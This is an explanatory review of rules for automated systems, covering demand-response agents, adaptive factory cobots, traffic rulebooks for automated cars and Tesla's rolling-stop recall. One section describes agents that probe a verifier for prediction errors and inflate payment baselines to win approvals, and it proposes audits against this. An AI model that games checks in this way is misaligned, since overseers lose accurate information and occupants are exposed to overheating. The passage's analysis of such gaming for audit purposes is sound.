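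The worked example provides compensation for a wrongful refusal but not for a wrongful approval that leaves people in an overheated room. Ghoroghi lists recourse for these people among the research questions. They would need it more than the operator does, because the operator knows what payment it lost and has an agent to complain on its behalf. An office worker would have to realise that a software decision caused the heat, and then find someone entitled to read the log.

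Ghoroghi acknowledges a related problem of legitimacy: agents will represent tenants who did not commission them. Ghoroghi proposes that procedures for consent, complaint and exit must be settled before such a system is deployed in an occupied building.

### Agents that learn the margin

The operator's agent earns more for a larger cut, and it learns from each refusal how far the plan missed. The first check took four seconds, so there would be time for about ten more attempts before the deadline. An agent that tries many cooling schedules will tend to find ones where the model's prediction is too low.

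If the model underestimates the top floor's temperature by half a degree on sunny afternoons, a plan with a predicted peak of 26.9 degrees has an expected peak of 27.4, and its chance of exceeding the ceiling rises from 1.6% to about 12%. The weekly recalibration might not reveal this if it averages the errors over every hour of the week. An auditor should therefore compare predicted and measured temperatures for the approved events alone. Limiting how many plans an agent may submit per request would also help.

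Agents could exploit the payment too. The grid pays for a reduction from a baseline, an estimate of what the building would otherwise have used. *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs* (2020) describes how customers may deliberately use more electricity to raise their baseline and earn a larger rebate. *Limiting gaming opportunities on incentive-based demand response programs* (2018) also warns that such estimates can lead to payments for reductions that never happened. The revised plan uses extra electricity from 13:30 to cool the building in advance. If the baseline included that half hour, the building could earn credit for a reduction from a baseline it had itself raised. The verifier's temperature checks would not catch this, although the log would record that the extra cooling was planned.

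Ghoroghi anticipates the general problem, citing Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being a good one once people use it for control. A model that is accurate on average may be inadequate when agents search for its errors. Ghoroghi proposes that the verifier publish its error bounds and log its past errors, model version and calibration dates. Version control would prevent anyone from changing the rules unnoticed. Auditors would count wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals separately.

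Publishing the error bounds makes the verifier accountable, but it also makes the verifier easier for agents to exploit. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the overall margin and show the errors by room and hour only to the auditor and the occupants' representatives. An operator that appealed could see the records for the disputed event.

The worked example does not specify who appoints and pays the auditor. Ghoroghi notes that current regulation, including the EU AI Act, certifies systems and providers one at a time and does not explicitly cover many compliant agents acting together. Without a legal requirement, the building's owner would probably hire the auditor, who would then have more reason to investigate lost payments than afternoons when the building was too hot.

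## A factory robot that adapts to the worker beside it

Collaborative robots, or cobots, are robot arms that share a workspace with people instead of standing behind a fence. An assembly worker can spend a whole shift within arm's reach of one. Every cobot needs some protection against hitting the person next to it. Some research systems also estimate how attentive or tired the person is, and adjust the robot's speed or its share of the work.

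### How far away the robot must stay

A cobot can work near people in different ways. Under power and force limiting, it may touch a person, but not hard enough to cause injury. Under speed and separation monitoring, it must stay far enough away to stop before it touches anyone. The smallest permitted gap is the protective separation distance. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, from 2016, adds up these terms:

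$$S = v_h\,(t_r + t_s) + v_r\,t_r + d_s + C + Z.$$

The person approaches at speed $v_h$ and the robot at speed $v_r$. The sensors and controller take time $t_r$ to react. The robot then takes time $t_s$ to stop and covers distance $d_s$ while braking. $C$ allows for how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and $Z$ allows for errors in the measured positions of person and robot.

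Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s and the robot moves at 0.5 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds. The terms before the two allowances are

$$1.6 \times 0.4 \;+\; 0.5 \times 0.1 \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \;=\; 0.64 + 0.05 + 0.075 \;=\; 0.765 \text{ m}.$$

Most of this distance comes from the person's walking. A sensor that took 0.1 seconds longer would add 21 cm. A slower robot can work closer to a person. Halving the robot's speed, with the same deceleration, would cut the total to about 44 cm, because the robot would also stop in half the time.

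Every term in this norm is a speed, a time or a distance, so a program can calculate it exactly. The formula assumes that the person keeps walking towards the robot, so the result does not depend on how alert they are. But somebody had to choose 1.6 m/s as the walking speed, and someone who runs or falls can move faster.

According to the machinery-safety company IBF Solutions, ISO 10218-2:2025 incorporates ISO/TS 15066, including its content on speed and separation monitoring. ISO (2025) still describes ISO/TS 15066 as a complement to the new standard. Designers should take the formula and its constants from the 2025 text because the revision may have changed them.

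Research cells often use simpler rules. In *Human intention recognition by deep LSTM and transformer networks*, a camera measures the distance $d$ between the robot's tool and the worker's hand. The robot works at normal speed beyond 30 cm and stops below 5 cm. In between, it moves at a fraction $k$ of its normal speed:

$$k = 10u^3 - 15u^4 + 6u^5, \qquad u = \frac{d - 5}{25},$$

with $d$ in centimetres. At 17.5 cm, for example, the robot moves at half speed. This curve avoids jerky changes, but 30 cm would be much too short for the speeds in the example above. A factory that used the rule would need a slower robot or a limit on the force of contact.

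### Speeding up when the worker is watching

Safety limits can also slow the worker down. In an assembly task described in *Socially interactive industrial robots*, the robot took about 50 seconds per cycle at the highest speed that EU safety rules on collisions allowed. The worker finished in about half that time and then had to wait for the robot.

Manzardo, Fraboni and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic velocity scaling for industrial collaborative robots*, tried to save time by tracking the worker's eyes. Their robot moves fastest near the point the worker is looking at, slows as it moves away from that point, and drops to a minimum speed when it leaves the worker's field of view. A second rule uses the worker's pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort, to adjust the robot's pace and keep the estimated mental workload near a baseline.

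Each of 26 participants assembled a wooden box with an industrial robot under three conditions, in random order:

| Average result | Fixed speed | Gaze rule | Gaze and pupil rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per cycle | 142.7 s | 120.9 s | 117.1 s |
| Assembly errors | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Scatter of gaze, relative to baseline | 1.065 | 1.017 | 1.008 |
| Smoothness of teamwork, out of 7 | 5.63 | 6.19 | 6.22 |
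| Acceptance, out of 5 | 3.85 | 4.18 | 4.20 |

Using both rules cut the cycle time by 18%, equivalent to about 22% more boxes an hour. The gaze rule alone produced 85% of the saving. The differences in errors were not statistically significant, though a study of this size could miss a modest increase. The improvement in acceptance was only marginally significant.

The claim that the robot reduced mental workload is weaker. Manzardo and colleagues measured workload by gaze entropy,

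$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the person is looking at area $i$. Somebody who divides their gaze equally between two areas scores 1, while somebody who looks at one of them 90% of the time scores 0.47. Earlier studies linked a higher score to greater mental demand. In this experiment, however, participants could make the robot faster by looking at it. They may have watched it more for that reason, which could lower the score without making the work any easier. The study also reports an improvement in the robot's perceived reliability, but uses the same gaze score to measure it.

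The safety argument is also incomplete. Manzardo and colleagues set the fixed speed at what they considered the maximum safe speed under ISO/TS 15066, and they attribute the shorter cycles to a faster robot. The adaptive robot therefore seems to have exceeded that speed while the worker was watching. They suppose that a worker who sees the robot is more likely to avoid it, which is plausible, but attentive people can still trip, and the separation formula does not account for attention. The reported measures do not include contacts or near misses. Manzardo and colleagues say that the eye tracker would need a certifiable connection to the robot for factory use.

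Several participants said they felt partly in control of the robot, which is an advantage over a fixed pace. But if a factory set its targets using the faster times, workers would have to keep watching the robot to meet them.

### Slowing down for a tired worker

Goonetilleke and Khalid (2026), in *Predictive fatigue-aware human-robot collaboration*, publish a complete rule for responding to fatigue. Their robot fetches objects that the worker points at. A camera tracks the worker's hand, and eye-tracking glasses record blinks. The software converts four measurements into scores between 0 and 1, then combines them:

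$$F = 0.30\,B + 0.25\,D + 0.30\,P + 0.15\,J.$$

$B$ is the score for blink rate, $D$ for the duration of blinks, $P$ for the share of time the eyes are closed, and $J$ for jerkiness of the hand. The result determines what the robot does:

| Fatigue score | Speed when following the hand | Time to fetch an object | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.30 | 100% | normal | none |
| 0.30 to 0.60 | 70% | 1.5 times normal | none |
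| 0.60 to 0.80 | 40% | 2.5 times normal | the worker must confirm movements, and confirm a handover twice |
| 0.80 and above | locked out | locked out | the robot ignores new pointing commands until the score falls |

Small differences can matter near a threshold. Twelve blinks a minute give a score of 0 for $B$, and 28 give a score of 1. Suppose a worker blinks 24 times a minute and has scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 on the other measures. $F$ is then 0.59. One more blink a minute raises it to 0.61, and the worker must start confirming the robot's movements. Dust or contact lenses could cause that extra blink.

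Goonetilleke and Khalid show that changing any weight by 20% moves only 3% to 6% of possible readings into a different band, but this doesn't establish that the score measures fatigue. They take the thresholds from the literature and leave calibration for individual workers to future work.

The trial had one operator. The eye-tracking glasses malfunctioned and kept sending gaze data even when nobody was wearing them, so the researchers simulated the fatigue readings. A separate rule slows the robot to a tenth of its speed for three seconds if the operator's pupils suddenly widen, which the software treats as a sign of acute stress. The researchers triggered that rule by pressing a key. The trial therefore shows that the robot responds correctly to a given score, but it didn't test whether a tired person would produce that score.

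In two sessions, the software received no gaze data and treated its gaze check as passed. This failure shows why an adaptive cell needs a safe response to bad data. Goonetilleke and Khalid state that their fatigue rules are not certified safety functions.

Slowing the robot may not help a tired worker who still has to finish the same number of parts, so other systems shift some of the work to the robot. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a system that uses a worker's movements to estimate how much energy they spend. If the estimate exceeds a safe limit, the robot takes over some tasks and returns them once the worker has recovered. Another system measures electrical activity in the worker's shoulder muscles, and the robot gradually does more of a shared task as the worker tires.

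### What the factory does with the reading

These systems change what one robot does, but the production schedule usually stays the same. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026) surveys 39 papers on worker sensing, scheduling and worker feedback. (Industry 5.0 is the European Commission's term for manufacturing that puts workers' needs first.) The survey found no publicly documented and validated system that uses live readings to change the schedule and takes the worker's feedback into account. It excludes proprietary systems, so a company may have built one without publishing it.

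The parts of such a robot exist separately. In one study, 43 workers wore sensors in a real manufacturing environment, and a model predicted their physical fatigue. The model was less accurate for demographic groups it had not been trained on. A dashboard displayed the fatigue scores but did not turn them into instructions for a worker or scheduler. Another study used recorded video of a single worker to identify risky tasks and assign them to cobots. This reassignment reduced ergonomic strain by 13%, but it was fixed and could not adjust to how a worker felt that day.

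Pereira and colleagues say worker monitoring is mature enough to use in operations. This seems fair for some measures of physical fatigue, but they also cite a 2025 review that found no reliable way to assess mental workload across workplaces. Much of the evidence on cobots comes from people unlike factory workers. *Understanding Workers’ Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, a review of 46 studies, found that most took place in laboratories and that the participants were mostly male students or laboratory staff aged about 29.

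Pereira and colleagues propose a system in which workers could override a decision before it takes effect. The system would also give workers explanations they could use, such as advice to lower the bench, instead of a list of the variables behind a fatigue score.

### Discipline and pace

Some of the norms that matter most to workers are hard for a robot to apply. Suppose a factory agrees never to use fatigue data to discipline anyone. The four-item notation can express this easily:

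$$(fatigue\_recorded;\ F(use\_in\_discipline);\ record\_deleted;\ penalty).$$

But the norm binds the employer, and the robot cannot check whether the employer obeys it. A manager may notice that one worker's fatigue score rises every afternoon, give that worker worse shifts months later and cite another reason. Software can restrict access to the data or delete it quickly. Manzardo and colleagues say that their system can discard gaze data immediately and keep pupil data for only one assembly cycle. Even so, coworkers could guess a worker's fatigue score by watching the robot slow down. Deletion can also hurt an injured worker, who may need the data to prove that the robot failed to respond to their fatigue.

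A speed dial is of little use to a worker with a fixed quota, even though adding one to a cell seems an easy way to give workers control of the pace. In *Communicating Through Avatars in Industry 5.0*, Klein, Prajod and colleagues (2025) interviewed three employees of a German manufacturer that uses cobots. The employees had tried a demonstration in which an on-screen character commented on their work. The cobot worker said he could not go home early, however often the character advised it, because he had a set number of engines to finish. At times the participants saw the character as a supervisor pressing them to work faster.

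The two managers in the group objected most strongly to recording, and one called it a "no-go". Three people from one company cannot represent the industry, but the managers' reaction suggests that employers may also have reasons to avoid collecting this data.

Employers can also use adaptation to get more work out of people. *Human-centered industry 5.0 technologies for occupational risk reduction* cites a study in which personalised workload management cut the average task time from 11.91 to 9.46 seconds, while heart rate rose from 78.5 to 82.1 beats a minute. The rise is small and need not be harmful, but the workers were not obviously better off. *Human-centric digital twins in industry 5.0* argues that employers should not use physiological data *solely* to maximise output. Employers could satisfy that rule too easily, by claiming that almost any increase in speed also improves comfort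 or safety.

A limit on output per hour would be easier to check. If the participants in Manzardo and colleagues' study had used the adaptive robot but made only as many boxes as before, they would have had almost 11 minutes free in every hour. A factory could give workers some of that time as rest. Workers would still not fully control the pace, but they could check the limit with a clock and a count of boxes, without any biometric data.

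Workers can also influence the choice of machine. In *Achieving Meaningful Collaboration*, Mol, Peternel and colleagues (2025) worked with KLM staff who repair aircraft engines. One of their tasks is blending, a fan-blade repair that requires human expertise. The researchers recreated the task in a laboratory and tried different ways of dividing the work between person and robot. They report initial findings, without figures, that the division affected people's workload, acceptance of the system and psychological wellbeing. Participants also used different strategies, which suggests that one fixed way for the robot to help would not suit everyone.

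The team then took a prototype cobot to the workshop. Workers suggested changes to the hardware, layout and software, and also proposed a mechanical alternative to the robot. The team developed two options: a mechanical system for one type of fan blade, and a robot that workers could adjust to their own way of doing the job. The mechanical system was cheaper, and workers without robotics training could use it to show the engineers how to do the task. It also seems to need no data about the worker, so there would be none to misuse. The workers might never have proposed it if the team had asked them only to choose the robot's settings.

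### Who may set the limits and read the records

The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Fant-Male and Pieters (2025) explain in *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration and Future Perspectives* that the ban covers emotions such as happiness, sadness and anger but not physical states such as pain and fatigue. Goonetilleke and Khalid's fatigue score therefore seems to fall outside the ban. Their rule about sudden stress is harder to classify. Slowing the robot for three seconds probably counts as a safety measure, but giving a manager a chart of each worker's stress probably does not. The character in the German demonstration followed a script, but a real version that read workers' moods to motivate them would probably be illegal.

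A fatigue system can still be "high-risk" under the Act. Fant-Male and Pieters point out that this category includes AI that allocates tasks according to individual behaviour or personal traits, or that monitors and evaluates workers. A robot that takes over tasks from tired people could well qualify. The Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU's Omnibus on AI had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

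Under Annex III of the EU Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, the manufacturer's risk assessment sets the limits of the robot's safety functions. Neither the operators nor the machine itself may change settings in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A supervisor therefore could not shorten the separation distance to increase output, but a worker could slow the robot down if this created no new danger. Fant-Male and Pieters add that the regulation advises designers to avoid imposing a rate of work.

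Annex III also requires records, separately from the AI Act's general logging duties. The machine must be able to keep a log of interventions and new versions of its safety software for five years. If its behaviour is self-evolving, it must also keep data on its safety software's decisions for one year. This could conflict with the promise to delete gaze and pupil data, because if a learning system used gaze to decide a safe speed, the manufacturer might have to keep some record of that gaze for a year.

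The regulation allows these records to be used only to prove to a national authority that the machine complies, and the authority must give reasons for requesting them. This rules out using the records to discipline the worker, but the provision does not give the worker a right to see them.

In Germany, section 87 of the Works Constitution Act requires an employer to get the agreement of the works council, the employees' elected representatives, before introducing technology designed to monitor behaviour or performance. Courts apply this to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. A works council could therefore insist on a ban on disciplinary use, early deletion of any data that the law does not require, and a limit on output.

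Employees have these rights only if they have elected a works council. Without one, a worker may have to object alone. Fant-Male and Pieters warn that employees may feel pressure to consent to the use of their data when it promises greater efficiency.

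## Traffic law written as ranked rules for automated cars

An automated car on a public road has to follow existing traffic law, which was written for people. People can judge a "safe gap" without a number, but engineers have to give the car one. They also have to decide which rule the car should break when it cannot follow them all, for example when it can avoid a pedestrian only by leaving its lane. One way to write that decision down is a rulebook, a set of driving rules ranked by priority.

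### From the Highway Code to a number

In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) translated the UK Highway Code's rules on junctions into a program. The Code highlights the word MUST where breaking a rule is an offence, and mostly uses softer words such as "should" to describe what a good driver does. Under rule 171, a driver at a stop sign MUST stop behind the white line. The rule then adds: "Wait for a safe gap in the traffic before you move off."

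The program states such rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that software can convert into the logic language Prolog. A simulated car that has stopped at the line queries the rules for permission to enter the junction. Checking the stop is easy, because the car's speed must reach zero while the whole car is behind the line. A "safe gap" needs a further definition. As an illustration, let $d$ be the distance to the nearest approaching car, $v$ its speed, $T$ the time needed to clear the junction and $m$ a safety margin. The gap is safe if

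$$\frac{d}{v} \geq T + m.$$

Suppose clearing the junction takes 4 seconds and traffic approaches at 30 mph (13.4 m/s). A margin of 1 second requires a gap of 67 m, and a margin of 3 seconds requires 94 m. Rule 171 contains neither figure. The larger margin is safer, but it could leave the car waiting a long time at a busy junction. The car also has to measure or assume the approaching traffic's speed, $v$. If the approaching driver is doing 40 mph, a gap of 67 m lasts 3.7 seconds, which is too short to clear the junction.

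Human drivers also use a margin, which a court can judge afterwards given the circumstances, but an engineer has to choose the margin $m$ before the car reaches the junction.

Many traffic rules also depend on time. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, survey the use of temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, write the speed limit as

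$$G_{[T_1,\,T_2]}\big(v(t) < v_{limit}\big),$$

where $G$ means "at every moment from $T_1$ to $T_2$". They score a violation by the square of the greatest excess. A car that peaks at 2 m/s over the limit scores 4, whether it speeds for one second or for ten minutes. Manas and colleagues point out that such graded scores help with words like "sufficient", where a bare yes or no loses information.

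Legal text also omits facts that every driver knows. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, start from a German rule that forbids drivers to overtake by using the oncoming lane where there is a solid white line. A program also needs to know that the line separates two lanes and that traffic in the other lane comes the opposite way. In words, their finished clause prohibits overtaking if all these conditions hold:

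- The driver and the other vehicle are driving in the same lane.
- The adjacent lane carries oncoming traffic.
- A solid white line separates the two lanes.
- The driver overtakes by using the adjacent lane.

The language model GPT-4.1 translated 20 rules that German courts had derived from this road marking. It got 15 right when prompted to work in stages, compared with 12 and 11 using two simpler methods. A newer model might do better, but with one translation in four wrong, a lawyer would have to check them all.

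Even a correctly translated traffic law may not cover every situation a car meets. The clause above applies only to overtaking a vehicle that is driving, so it doesn't settle whether a car may cross the line to give a pedestrian more room.

### Comparing manoeuvres with a rulebook

Censi and colleagues proposed rulebooks in 2019. One of them has since extended the idea to uncertain situations (Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*). A rulebook has three components:

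- a set of rules, which can include comfort and progress as well as law;
- for each rule $r$, a number $r(x) \geq 0$ that measures how badly an outcome $x$ violates it, with 0 for full compliance;
- a priority order, in which $r' > r$ means that $r'$ outranks $r$.

The order may leave some pairs of rules equal or incomparable, in which case neither can excuse a violation of the other. Let $x \preceq y$ mean that $x$ is at least as good as $y$. Then

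$$x \preceq y \iff \forall r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y)\ \ \exists r' > r:\ r'(x) < r'(y).$$

In words, whenever $x$ violates a rule more than $y$ does, there must be a higher-priority rule that $x$ violates less.

In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 m ahead. These are the scores for four possible trajectories (planned paths with their timing) if somebody steps into the road:

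| Trajectory | Collision | Lane keeping | Traffic flow | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow gently | 175 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | 0 | 15 | 12.25 |
| Move over 1 m at full speed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Collision avoidance ranks first and lane keeping second. Traffic flow and comfort come last and are not ranked against each other. The collision score is the square of the impact speed. The lane-keeping score is the deviation in metres, and the traffic-flow score is how far the car's lowest speed falls below the limit. The comfort score is the square of any deceleration beyond a comfortable 1 m/s².

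Braking and moving over both avoid the pedestrian, so they tie on collision avoidance, the only rule ranked above lane keeping. Braking is strictly better because it does better on lane keeping, which outranks traffic flow and comfort, the two rules on which it does worse.

If traffic flow outranks lane keeping instead, the car moves over. Moving over still does worse on lane keeping, but it does better on traffic flow, with a score of 0 against 15 for braking, and no higher-ranked rule favours braking. If the two rules were incomparable, neither trajectory would be at least as good as the other, and something outside the rulebook would have to decide.

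Under the original order, the car would also stop completely to avoid moving one centimetre from its lane position, because a rulebook provides no way to weigh a small violation of one rule against a large violation of another.

The example's four rules also omit the danger of hitting other vehicles, although the example was inspired by an incident in Romania in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road. A real rulebook would need a rule about other vehicles, ranked above both lane keeping and traffic flow, before anyone could safely swap the order of those two.

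### Choosing before anyone steps out

A car must choose its trajectory before it knows what pedestrians will do, and its choice can influence them. In the example, the probability that somebody steps out is 0.001 if the car keeps its speed, whether or not it moves over. The probability rises to 0.01 if the car slows gently, because some people take this as an invitation to cross, and to 0.02 if it brakes hard. Slowing gently has an expected collision score of 1.75, almost eight times the 0.225 for keeping speed.

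Wongpiromsarn gives each rule a risk measure $\rho$, which reduces the possible scores of a trajectory $\tau$ to one number, and a threshold $\gamma$ for the risk that the designer accepts:

$$r_{risk}(\tau) = \max\{\rho(r_\tau) - \gamma,\ 0\}.$$

The car then compares trajectories by these new scores, in the same priority order as before. The measure could be the average, the worst case or a limit on the probability of a violation. The choice has a large effect:

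| Collision risk the designer accepts | Lane deviation accepted | Preferred trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 chance in 1,000 of any impact | none | keep going |
| no impact, even in the worst case | none | brake to a stop |
| no impact, even in the worst case | 1 m | move over |
| worst-case impact at up to 14 m/s | none | slow gently |

All four rows use the original priority order. The rule in the last row allows the car to hit somebody at 50 km/h. Few regulators would knowingly approve that, but it wouldn't be obvious from a threshold of "196" in a configuration file.

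Thresholds can also hide a difference between actions. If the designer accepts both a 1-in-1,000 chance of impact and a deviation of 1 m, continuing and moving over both score zero on every rule. The rulebook then ranks them equally, although only moving over avoids the pedestrian in every scenario.

If the chance of somebody stepping out were 0.002 instead of 0.001, continuing would no longer meet the first row's limit. In a real car, prediction software would estimate that chance.

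### Orders fitted to human judgements

Chang and colleagues collected 19 driving rules and sorted them into groups. The rules have more than $10^{35}$ possible orders, so users rearrange whole groups instead of individual rules. For an ambulance on duty, they might place progress above the rules on staying in the correct part of the road.

The researchers compared their default order with existing human judgements covering 92 driving scenarios. Annotators had seen pairs of trajectories and picked the better one.

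| Method | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|
| Default order | 80.9% |
| Default order with tuned thresholds | 81.8% |
| Random forest, a machine-learning method | 82.3% |
| Separate order fitted to each scenario | 85–86% |

The median annotator agreed with the group's overall preference about 84% of the time, so the default order does nearly as well as one could expect. It is also much easier to inspect than a random forest. The fitted orders' figure is less impressive because the method seems to choose each order using the same judgements it is then scored against. A car in a new situation would have no such judgements.

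In one scenario, several pedestrians walk close to the car, and the default order favours an evasive manoeuvre that increases the clearance. Most annotators preferred the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Chang and colleagues suggest that rules should distinguish violations the car causes from those that others cause, which the default order does not do.

A rule's wording can matter as well as its rank. By default, the whole car must stay on the correct side of the road. When the researchers checked only the car's centre, 69 preferences changed and agreement fell by two points. An engineer could therefore loosen the rule without changing the priority order.

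People's agreement with a ranking of traffic rules is useful evidence about the ranking but a poor reason to make it law. On a road with a 65 mph limit where most people drive at 80, a ranking fitted to drivers' preferences could give the speed limit very low priority. The people most at risk from fast cars may not have expressed a preference.

### Ten plans a second

A moving car cannot spend long comparing trajectories. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, present a controller that plans three seconds ahead and makes a new plan ten times a second. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. Their controller sorts rules into four tiers and charges a penalty for violations, summed over the steps of the plan:

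$$10^8 s_1^2 + 10^5 s_2^2 + 10^2 s_3^2 + s_4^2.$$

Here $s_1$ is the violation allowed in the safety tier, and $s_2$, $s_3$ and $s_4$ are those for regulation, comfort and efficiency. The controller minimises this sum together with other terms, such as effort. This only approximates a rulebook, because a large enough benefit in a lower tier can outweigh a violation in a higher one. With these weights, the sum penalises exceeding the speed limit by 1 m/s as much as coming about 5 mm inside the 3 m buffer around another road user. That trade is harmless, but it depends on the weights and buffer that engineers chose.

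The researchers tested the controller on 150 simulated scenarios based on recordings of real traffic. It relaxed its rules on these shares of time steps:

| Rule | Tier | Steps on which the controller relaxed it |
|---|---|---|
| Collision buffer | safety | 2.5% |
| Road edge | safety | 4.9% |
| Speed limit | regulation | 1.6% |
| Route | regulation | about 17% |

The controller relaxed both safety rules more often than the speed limit, which ranks below them, so these rates are weak evidence for Hajieghrary and colleagues' view that the tiers work as intended. They have better evidence from a test that gave all four tiers the same weight. In that test, average compliance with 16 safety and legal rules was 0.91 percentage points below that of the recorded human drivers, compared with 0.04 points below when the tiers were ranked.

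The 2.5% is not a crash rate, because the controller measures the buffer between the centres of two road users. It can relax the rule without a collision, and it can also satisfy the rule during a collision, since two cars 4.5 m long touch nose to tail when their centres are still 4.5 m apart.

The differences on individual rules are larger than the average of 0.04 points. The controller kept to the speed limit on 97.3% of steps, compared with 99.5% for the human drivers, and stayed on the drivable surface on 97.9%, compared with 100%. It made up for this partly by following other vehicles less closely. A priority order is supposed to prevent this kind of trade, so inspectors should ask for separate results for each rule.

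The controller has no term for 12 of the 25 rules in the evaluation, including those on stop signs and giving way at crossings. It did well on some of these rules because the situations they cover rarely arose.

With a limit on computing time, the longest calculation took 104 milliseconds, just over the 100 milliseconds available. About one calculation in eight reached the limit, and the car then used the best plan found by then. The simulation also gave the controller perfect information about its surroundings, which no real car has.

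The log is the most useful feature for an auditor. Every cycle, the controller records how far it relaxed each rule it enforces. An investigator could see whether a car crossed the road edge to keep its distance from a cyclist.

### Twenty systems under one monitor

An outsider can also check a car without access to its rules. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (April 2026), Jian, Yu and colleagues describe a monitor that compares a car's movements with Chinese traffic law. They divided five legal documents into 310 provisions and labelled each with the conditions in which it applies, such as a particular road marking. The system retrieves a provision when the current situation meets all its conditions, and a language model then extracts what the driver must or must not do.

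The researchers tried the monitor at a national competition with 20 automated driving systems from research institutions. Real cars drove on real roads while software added virtual traffic, which let the organisers stage dangerous encounters safely. The 15 scenarios combined road markings with virtual vehicles that reacted to the car. The researchers designed them to induce violations and modelled them on places where human drivers often break the law.

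The violation rate is the share of systems that committed a given type of violation. Two types dominated:

- **Failing to yield:** more than half of the systems did not yield properly to those with priority. These included emergency vehicles, pedestrians at marked crossings, and oncoming traffic going straight at junctions without lights.
- **Crossing markings illegally:** 85%, or 17 of the 20, crossed double yellow lines, changed lanes across a solid white line or kept straddling a dashed one.

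A competition is good for comparing systems because they all face the same staged situations. These failures were also common among separately built systems. Jian and colleagues suggest that many systems represent other road users as physical objects to avoid, without representing who has priority. This is plausible, but the monitor records only movements, so it cannot confirm this explanation.

The results don't show how often automated cars break the law in ordinary traffic, because a system that broke a rule once counts the same as one that broke it in every scenario. Research prototypes may also drive worse than commercial robotaxis, and a team trying to win may accept risks that a taxi company would not. Human drivers might have done badly too, and testing them in the same 15 scenarios would have made the figures much more informative. Since the other traffic was virtual, the test gives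 little evidence about whether the cars' cameras would detect a real ambulance.

Experts confirmed the monitor's results, but checking the violations it flagged would not reveal the ones it missed. In a separate test, Jian and colleagues compared the wording of the monitor's requirements with versions written by people. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, so some requirements were probably incomplete or wrong.

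A monitor also needs a way to handle justified violations. A car that crosses a solid line to avoid hitting a pedestrian breaks one rule to obey a more important one, and Jian and colleagues leave such exceptions to future work. In Sartor and colleagues' simulation, monitors log potential violations, and separate "validators" later decide whether each is punishable, using the car's own record of its reasoning. Separating the two tasks seems better, because violations could be hidden from a regulator if the monitor itself excused them.

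### Who sets the order

Wongpiromsarn suggests that a regulator could write the rulebook and use it to judge what a car did, while the designer adds risk measures and thresholds for planning. This would leave the designer with most of the power, because in the pedestrian example the designer could get any of the four trajectories without changing the regulator's ranking of the rules. A regulator that cares about the result would also have to set, or at least approve, the collision threshold.

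Passengers could reasonably control a few settings, such as whether the ride is smoother or faster, since the discomfort is mostly their own. They should not be able to lower the priority of collision avoidance, because people outside the car bear much of the risk. The smart home that had to rank its stakeholders' values raised a similar problem, but its residents could discuss the ranking, whereas a pedestrian 25 m away cannot negotiate with a car.

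Manufacturers will set whatever the regulator and passenger do not. Sartor and colleagues argue that at the highest levels of automation, liability should fall mostly on manufacturers and programmers. This would give manufacturers a reason to prevent collisions, but a much weaker reason to prevent small violations that only inconvenience others, such as blocking a lane.

Researchers have published the rule rankings and many of the thresholds in these papers, but commercial makers may prefer to keep theirs secret. Some cars have no explicit ranking to publish. Jian and colleagues note that most driving models learn their behaviour implicitly from data. A regulator can still apply its own rulebook to such a car, because the method requires only the trajectories of the car and the road users around it.

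Publishing the order of the rules would not be enough, because readers would also need the thresholds, the rule definitions and the predicted probabilities. Most pedestrians could do little with these details. A regulator could instead publish a set of situations with the manoeuvre it expects in each, and require makers to rerun them after every software update. People who don't know the value of $\gamma$ could then still object that a car ought to stop for a child near the kerb.

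## Driverless cars that broke traffic law, and who could find out

Carmakers have had to answer for software that broke traffic law on American roads, and public records show who noticed the violations. Many of these records come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that handles vehicle defects. NHTSA does not approve driving software before it goes on the road, but a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the agency and fix it. This counts as a recall even if the fix is only a software download.

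### A setting for rolling through stop signs

On 20 October 2020, Tesla sent an update to the customers testing its Full Self-Driving (Beta) feature, which drives the car while a person supervises. The update allowed the car to pass a stop sign without stopping. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), Tesla lists seven conditions that all had to hold:

- The function was enabled in the car's profile settings.
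- The car was approaching an all-way stop, a junction where every road has a stop sign.
- The car was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Tesla had written a precise norm that allowed the car to pass a stop sign without stopping completely, so the violation did not result from a sensor fault or a programming error.

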